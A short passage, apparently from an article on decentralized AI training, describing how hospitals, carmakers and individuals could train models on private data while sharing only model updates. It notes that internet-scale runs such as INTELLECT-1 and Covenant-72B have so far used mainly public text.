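Decentralized training might also use private data. Hospitals, carmakers and individuals hold far more information than the public internet contains, and many do not want to hand it to an AI company. With privacy-preserving methods, each owner could train on its own data and share only the changes to the model. Kryś and colleagues think this could produce models that suit local needs better and help countries cooperate without sending data across borders. They think decentralized training may have a real advantage over a large data center here.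 The large training runs over the internet so far have not tested this, since INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B learned mainly from public text.
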